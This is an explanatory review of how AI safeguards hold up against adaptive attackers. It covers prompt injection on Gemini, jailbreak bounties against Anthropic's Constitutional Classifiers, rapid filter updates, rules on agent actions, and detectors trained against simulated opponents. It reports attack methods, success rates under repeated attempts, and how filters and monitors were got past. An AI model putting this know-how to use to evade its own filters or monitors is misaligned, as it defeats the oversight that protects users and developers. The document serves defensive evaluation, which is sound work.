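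The researchers used three automated programs to search for attacks, then tested the best attacks on conversations the programs had not used. Finding a highly successful attack on unprotected Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

Shi and colleagues first compared eight defences on Gemini 2.0. Some added instructions to the prompt, and others were classifiers that judged the hidden text, the model's response or both. One classifier flagged improbable strings of words. Even when its threshold was strict enough to flag 1% of harmless text, which they considered a high error rate, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

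Eight defences and three search programs made 24 combinations. In 16 of them, attacks developed against the defence did at least as well as attacks developed without it, and in the other eight they did worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search program poor feedback without making the model any safer. Testers therefore need to run both kinds of attack and count the result of whichever does more damage.

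Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks, each paired with a response that ignored the hidden instructions. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, with averages calculated from the published results.

| Test | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
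| Email, new attacks, average of three programs | 80.3% | 32.9% |
| Email, new attacks, best program | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Calendar, new attacks, average of three programs | 98.5% | 51.4% |
| Calendar, new attacks, best program | 100% | 94.6% |

Shi and colleagues wrote that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's resistance if they had stopped at the old attacks in the first row, which suggest that training solved four fifths of the problem. The rows are not fully comparable, because the old and new attacks involved different tools. Still, the best new attack on the calendar tool succeeded about 19 times in 20. The averages also understate the risk, because an attacker can choose the best method.

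Warning the model in the prompt not to reveal private information cut the success rate of that calendar attack from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning is only a few sentences long, so it adds little to the running cost. But users sometimes want the model to share private information with someone they trust, and the warning could prevent that.

Training did not noticeably harm Gemini's general ability. It scored 1392 on the public leaderboard LMArena, level with other leading models, although that score would barely change if the model occasionally refused a harmless request. The attack results cover the model alone, without the further safeguards Google puts around the version it releases.

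### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published results for several versions of the filters on its model Claude, including what it changed after people got past them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, an input filter and an output filter that block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

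The researchers begin with a written list of what is allowed, such as explaining school chemistry, and what is forbidden, such as explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. They call this list a constitution. A language model uses it to generate many sample questions and answers, then rewrites them in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers train the filters on these samples. The output filter updates its score as Claude writes and cuts the answer off when the score passes the threshold. To cover a new danger, the researchers can change the list and generate new samples without waiting for real attacks.

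Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get past a prototype filter with a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unfiltered model would give. But the filter also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict for real use.

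An improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The filters cut the success rate of computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but that test was static, and the people in the bounty programme had attacked the prototype, not this version.

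Anthropic then opened a filtered Claude to the public for a week in February 2025 and left the filters unchanged. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the system. For the first five days, nobody got past the filters on all eight questions. In the last two days, four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% from the static test did not indicate how long the filters would last.

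The public trial was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Real attackers would have to work that out themselves, though they would have more than a week.

Whether a filter has been broken is partly a matter of judgement. In nine of the bounty programme's reports, the model answered more than six questions at half the detail of an unfiltered model, but in none did it answer more than five at full detail. Anthropic disputed a researcher's later claim to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information.

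### What changed in the successor

Further testing turned up two groups of attacks that worked against the first design. Both exploited the fact that one filter read only the question and the other only the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe three changes:

1. They replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the question. This made attacks harder but cost 50% more to run.
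2. They put a cheaper filter in front of it. The cheap filter screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to the expensive one. It never refuses anything itself, so it can afford many false positives.
3. They replaced the cheap filter with a probe, a simple classifier that uses numbers Claude already calculates while writing. It costs almost nothing to run, and its score also counts in the final decision.

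The table compares the designs. A serious break is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Design | Running cost (separate filters = 100) | Testers' attempts | Serious breaks | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
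| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the last design adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude. It also says that refusals have fallen by 87%, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.050%. The table supports a smaller improvement. The new rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% for separate filters, and two earlier designs refused slightly less often than the last one.

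The evidence for greater security is also weaker than the evidence for reduced computation. At the rate for separate filters, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious breaks. Finding only one could easily be luck, since the chance of finding one or fewer at that rate is more than one in ten. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design that lacked the probe, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

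### Effort, repeated attempts and bans

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that was. But a filter that a determined expert can beat may still be worth having if it makes attacks slower, less useful or riskier.

Some evidence suggests that better filters take longer to beat. Testers estimated that they spent an average of 27 hours finding each of four universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's filters that read question and answer separately. They found one for the filter that reads both together, and it took 100 hours. With only five jailbreaks, the difference is suggestive at best.

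Evading a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions, but only 49% when they used one method of evading the filters and 32.3% when they used another. Because the two methods lowered the score by different amounts, they worried that an attacker might find a third that lowers it less.

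An attacker who can keep trying succeeds more often than the single-attempt rate suggests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, the rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The actual rates were lower, probably because in some cases nearly every attempt failed.

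An attack's success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts on the newer Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Operators can limit the number of attempts by banning accounts. Suppose a hypothetical operator bans an account after 20 flagged prompts, and the filter flags half of an attacker's prompts. At one serious break per 198,000 attempts, the attacker would lose nearly 5,000 accounts before succeeding. An attacker who practised on another model first might lose far fewer, since some attacks that work on one model also work on others.

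Anthropic says that outside its public trial it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger the filters, but it gives no figures for how much this would help. Banning accounts is less useful against hidden instructions, because the account that triggers the filter belongs to the victim.

### Updating the filter quickly

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed that defenders should put less effort into stopping every attack in advance and more into learning from the first few that succeed. They tested this with six kinds of jailbreak. For each kind, they took one successful example, had a language model write 1,000 similar ones, and retrained an input filter on them. Later attacks of the same kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Modified versions, which the filter had not trained on, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. The researchers adjusted the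 filter's threshold so that it refused harmless prompts about as often as before, so the improvement did not come from making the filter stricter.

However, the researchers chose the modified versions themselves, and nobody studied the updated filter to look for a way around it. The method also has label delay, because someone has to notice a successful attack before it can be labelled.

How often a filter needs updating depends on how fast attacks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A filter trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own classifications, with no new labels from people, cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

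Retraining a filter on its own labels works only while new attacks resemble old ones. If the filter misses an entirely new kind of attack, it labels that attack harmless and is then trained on the error. As a backup, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that checks whether a suspicious prompt makes a model answer questions it should refuse. This detector missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, but it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the retrained filter had missed.

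The decline in this study was probably not adversarial drift in the strict sense. Many of the jailbreaks came from a public website where people voted for the ones that worked on chatbots, and the researchers assumed that attackers were not adapting to their filter. Weekly updates may therefore be fast enough to keep up with shared jailbreaks, but not with someone working on one particular filter. In Anthropic's public trial, the first participants got through on the sixth day.

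Anthropic updated its filters in this way in 2026, after a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls on its models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Like the results of Peng and colleagues, this figure applies to an attack the defender already knew.

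The filters on Fable 5 also have a wider safety margin than those on earlier models, so they block more prompts close to the boundary. Anthropic accepts that this stops more harmless requests. Lowering the threshold in advance in the model of Hardt and colleagues is the same choice, with the same drawback. One way to limit it is to vary the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms, with additional safeguards in Fable 5.1, the form for general use.

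### Limiting what an agent may do

Hidden instructions do most of their damage when an agent acts on them by sending a message, moving money or deleting a file. An ordinary program can check each action against fixed rules, whatever the model has read. For instance, a rule could forbid an agent that has opened a stranger's email from paying any account the user has not named.

Narisetty and colleagues compare this to how programmers dealt with SQL injection, in which attackers type database commands into a web form. Programmers solved that problem by making the database treat everything typed into the form as data, not by getting better at recognising malicious text. A language model has no reliable way to separate instructions from data, so Narisetty and colleagues argue that the separation has to come from outside the model.

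CaMeL, one system of this kind, tracks where each piece of information came from and what the agent may do with it. In published tests, it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It also processed nearly three times as much text, which raises the running cost.

These were static tests, so Narisetty and colleagues ran an adaptive one on a similar system, Progent, which checks each use of a tool against a set of rules. With a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, Progent cut the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with knowledge of Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. Since it did worse than the standard attacks, it was probably not very strong, and the researchers tried only one handwritten template. The result is encouraging, but a long public trial would provide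 much stronger evidence.

Rules about actions do not help against jailbreaks that ask for dangerous information, because the answer itself does the harm. The rules also depend on knowing which text to trust. These systems generally trust whatever the user types, so a user who pastes a stranger's message into a request can give the stranger's instructions the same authority as their own.

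## Training a detector against simulated opponents before release

Defenders usually retrain a detector after attackers have found a way past it, but they can also build their own attacker and simulate several rounds of attack and retraining before release. Dalvi and colleagues did a simple version of this in 2004 with their adversary-aware spam filter. In recent work, the attacker is a second model that learns by trial and error, and researchers call the process co-evolution.

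### The training loop

The details vary, but the loop usually runs like this:

1. Developers train a first detector on past examples.
2. They keep the detector fixed while the attacker model tries to get past it. The attacker receives a reward for each success, so it gradually shifts towards whatever works.
3. They keep the attacker fixed and train the detector on the new attacks, together with innocent inputs so that it doesn't learn to flag everything.
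4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither side improves much or the computing budget runs out.

There is no label delay, because the developers know which inputs the simulated attacker wrote. Training also seems to work better when the attacker and detector keep adapting to each other than when the detector trains on a fixed set of attacks. *DARWIN* (2026), a paper on input filters for language models, compares the two methods using the same number of examples. Training on a fixed set written by the finished attacker gave an average recall of 89.6% across nine test sets, while training with continued adaptation gave 95.0%.

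Developers need to test a detector against opponents from outside the current round of training, because they can't judge progress by how the detector and its current attacker do against each other. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained attackers to hide security weaknesses in computer code and detectors to find them. The attackers evaded the current detectors about 14% of the time throughout training, even though both sides were improving. The attackers' success against the original detectors rose from 19% to 37%, and the detectors' accuracy against the original attackers rose from 62% to 89%. A detector's score can also rise just because its attacker has stopped improving.

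### Why one opponent is not enough

A single attacker tends to find one working trick and repeat it. The detector learns to recognise that trick, but may get worse at spotting others that no longer appear in its training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that writes prompt injections for training the company's other models. In early experiments against a single defending model, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks. Against many, it had to look for each one's weaknesses, and attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

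Old opponents are also worth keeping. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail, which approves or blocks each action an AI agent proposes, against a series of four attackers. The second attacker did better against the third version of the guardrail than the third or fourth attacker did. The test had only 65 cases, so the difference could be due to chance, but a developer who kept only the newest attacker could not have noticed it.

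### Simulated influence accounts

The most informative test of the method involves accounts that pose as ordinary users to spread propaganda for a state. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used Twitter's archives of 20 such campaigns, which Twitter had removed between 2018 and 2021. They trained on twelve and tested on eight later ones.

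Detectors trained in the ordinary way had trouble with these archived accounts, even though nobody running the accounts was reacting to the detectors. The detectors had mostly learned the habits of one operator. Standard designs reached an F1 of 0.84 to 0.92 on accounts from the operator they had trained on, but only 0.52 to 0.55 on another operator's. These F1 scores are averages over the two kinds of account, so guessing gives about 0.5.

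Tian and Rizoiu built their simulated accounts by training a model to imitate the posting histories of real accounts in the twelve campaigns. At each step, a simulated account chooses the emotion of its next post, whether to write something or retweet, and how long to wait. A separate language model, which does not change during training, writes the text. The detector reads the posts one at a time and, after each one, flags the account, clears it or waits for more. Its penalty for missing a propaganda account is twice its penalty for flagging an innocent one.

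The simulated accounts had three starting points. Some only imitated real accounts, some had first learned to attract reactions from readers, and some had practised evading an ordinary detector. From each starting point, the researchers trained one set of accounts to avoid detection, one to attract reactions, and one to do both. A tenth set never adapted. The researchers paired each set with its own detector, then tested every set against every detector and ranked the sets by how often their accounts escaped. Finally, they trained one detector on all ten sets, starting with the easiest to catch.

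The final detector missed 15% of the simulated accounts, while a detector trained only on the archives missed 43%. Their false positive rates were similar, at 10% and 12%. This comparison favours the final detector, because it had trained on the accounts it was tested on.

### Fresh attackers against a frozen detector

Tian and Rizoiu therefore froze each detector and trained new attackers against it for 100 rounds. The table shows the share of propaganda accounts each detector missed, first against the original attackers and then against the new ones.

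| Detector trained on | Attackers that began by imitating | Attackers that began by seeking reactions | Attackers that began with evasion practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 41% → 78% | 28% → 52% | 46% → 81% |
| One game, against attackers with evasion practice | 33% → 64% | 24% → 41% | 19% → 31% |
| All ten games, random order | 22% → 37% | 17% → 26% | 21% → 34% |
| All ten games, easiest first | 15% → 23% | 12% → 18% | 16% → 22% |

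In the worst case, the detector trained only on archives missed 81% of the accounts, compared with 23% for the detector trained on all ten games in order. The innocent accounts were real histories that did not change, so each frozen detector's false positive rate also stayed constant. The better results therefore did not come from flagging more people.

The detector in the second row is a specialist. It missed 31% of new attackers that started the same way as those it had trained against, but 64% of those that started by imitating real accounts. A developer who tested it only on the familiar kind would have greatly overestimated how many attackers it could catch.

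Even for the best detector, the worst miss rate rose from 16% to 23%, and more than 100 rounds of training might have raised it further. The exact percentages are also uncertain. On a separate set of validation accounts, two of the new attackers escaped the random-order detector more than half the time at some point in training, although their final miss rates in the table are 37% and 34%. No attacker escaped the detector trained in order even half the time.

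The order of training affected how well the detector worked on real accounts from operators outside the training data. Training on the easiest attackers first gave an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for random order and 0.67 for hardest first. Starting with the hardest attackers was no better than training against a single kind of attacker.

The games also showed that evasion can conflict with an operator's other aims. Accounts that had learned to attract reactions and kept pursuing them turned to rapid, emotional retweeting, which the archive-trained detector already recognised. When accounts tried both to attract reactions and to evade detection, their gain in evasion was 12 percentage points smaller for two of the starting points and 3 points smaller for the third. Dalvi and colleagues had assumed a similar conflict for spammers.

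### The same detector on real campaigns

Real operators ran the eight campaigns kept for testing. The table compares the final detector with the one trained only on archives and with IOHunter, an earlier detector that also uses connections between accounts but was not trained against simulated opponents.

| F1 on real accounts | Archives only | IOHunter | Final detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known operators, later campaigns | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
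| New operators | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| New operators, later period | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Training against simulated opponents clearly helped, but IOHunter did nearly as well by measuring something else. The two detectors' scores differ by 0.02 or 0.03, about as much as scores vary between training runs. IOHunter did worse against the simulated accounts, which is unsurprising because only the final detector had trained on them. Tian and Rizoiu did not train new attackers against IOHunter, so its resistance to adaptation is unknown.

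The largest gain was on accounts run by Russian military intelligence, which mostly wrote original posts instead of retweeting. With the threshold set to flag 10% of innocent accounts, recall rose from 42% to 73%, or from about 21 to about 37 of the archive's 51 accounts.

The results show that training against simulated opponents helped the detector recognise unfamiliar operators. They can't show how real operators would respond to the detector, because none of these operators had encountered it. The archives also contain only accounts that Twitter caught, so a campaign that evaded Twitter completely would be missing from both the training and test data.

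### Hidden weaknesses in code

Pahwa and colleagues had an unusually reliable way to check their attackers' work. The attacker has to complete a programming task while hiding a given type of security weakness in the code. A program then builds the code, tests it and tries to exploit the weakness. The attacker gets a reward only if the code works and the exploit succeeds, so it gets none for code that only looks dangerous.

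They trained four attackers and four detectors together. Every 50 rounds, they replaced the weakest attacker and the weakest detector with variations on stronger ones, and they favoured attackers that hid weaknesses in different ways. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages recall with the share of harmless code changes that the detector passes, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training | Application used in training | Four new applications |
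|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Fixed examples | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| One attacker and one detector | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Four attackers and four detectors | 87.0% | 64.8% |

The full method beat training on fixed examples by 13 points on the familiar application and by 5.5 points on new ones, so less than half of the improvement carried over. The attacker also had to keep adapting during training, because a detector trained against an attacker that never changed reached only 60.8% on the new applications.

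A larger version of the detector searched real software projects for 172 weaknesses listed in public security advisories. It found 7 without special training, 10 after training on fixed examples, 14 after training with one attacker and one detector, and 18 with four of each. Training on seven applications instead of one raised the total to 23, so more varied software helped about as much as more varied opponents. The detector found one of the 31 hardest weaknesses, while the best published system found seven.

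False alarms would still be a problem in practice. On the familiar application, the smaller detector caught 84% of weaknesses and flagged 10% of harmless changes. If 1% of changes contained a weakness, fewer than 8% of its alarms would point to an actual weakness.

### Smaller gains with each round

More rounds of training against simulated opponents do not keep improving a detector at the same rate. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) measured this in *NETGUISE* for a detector that a censor might use, which identifies the kind of application in use from the size, direction and timing of the first 30 packets of an encrypted connection. The attacker tries to make a blocked application pass for one particular allowed application, and succeeds only if the detector names that allowed application.

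In each of four rounds, the researchers retrained the detector on the original traffic plus the latest disguised traffic, then trained a new attacker against it. The attacker's success rate fell from 82.4% to 62.8%, then to 52.4%, 46.8% and 43.5%. The drops were 19.6, 10.4, 5.6 and 3.3 percentage points, each a little over half the one before. If that pattern continued, the rate would level off at about 39%, although four rounds are too few to be sure.

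These success rates are higher than a real attacker could expect. In this experiment the attacker saw all 30 packets before altering the first, which is impossible on a live connection. When it had to alter each packet before seeing the next, its success rate on the same data averaged 33.2%, even against a detector that had not been retrained. The researchers did not repeat the four rounds under those conditions. They also discarded the disguised traffic from earlier rounds, and keeping it might have improved the detector.

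How much retraining recovers also depends on how many alternatives the attacker has. In the same experiment, the success rates of two older evasion methods fell from about 60% to about 17%. Having the detector examine more packets also cut the newer attacker's success, to 43.6% with 50 packets and 26.1% with 100, without any of the four rounds of retraining. But the attacker still altered only the first 30 packets, so these figures don't show how well it would do after adapting to the change.

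Man and colleagues' gains stopped sooner. Without a guardrail, attacks on their training cases succeeded 96.9% of the time. The average success rate fell early, then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5% in later rounds. They chose to use the second of their four guardrails because the later ones were no better.

### Moves the simulation leaves out

A simulated attacker can search only among the moves its designers give it. The simulated influence accounts could change only the emotion, type and timing of their posts, while a real operator could also buy old accounts, coordinate them in a new way or move to another platform. Pahwa and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their attackers learn new ways to hide a known type of weakness but can't introduce a new type. The attacker in *Whetstones* changed its behaviour only within limits that Luo set.

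Giving a simulated attacker more freedom can make it less realistic. Tian and Rizoiu penalised their imitating accounts for straying far from real behaviour. Without the penalty, the accounts escaped detection 5 to 8 percentage points more often, but their similarity to real accounts fell from 0.71 to 0.42. Some of the new behaviour might never occur on a real platform, but some might be what a clever operator would try next, and researchers can't tell which from the archives.

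Developers can simulate an opponent's new tactic by leaving a whole type of attack out of training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes such a test for a detector that monitors computer chips for signs of secret AI training. Over five rounds, the researchers devised 20 families of evasion. They trained the detector on 19 families, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each family. This is harder than testing on new examples of familiar attacks, though the same team invented all 20 families.

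Another option is to change the attacker after training. Man and colleagues used one language model as the attacker in training and a different one in their main test, where the second could read every refusal and adjust. It succeeded 78.4% of the time without a guardrail and 14.1% with one. But both attackers could insert text only in the user's messages and the results from the agent's tools.

Attacks that a model finds in simulation can work on real systems. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. This result is a reason to train against such attackers, but it doesn't show that a defence trained this way will stop human attackers.

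There seems to be no published test in which people tried to get past a detector trained by co-evolution and could revise their attacks. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on language models. Wallace and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, then replayed attacks that people had written for the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues. None worked, but people had written them against other models and had no chance to try again. In the study by Guo and colleagues, people could adapt their attacks, and GPT-5-Mini was still harder to beat after extra training on exercises in which an attacker tries to make the model break its instructions. That study is therefore the closest of these tests to a trial against human opponents.
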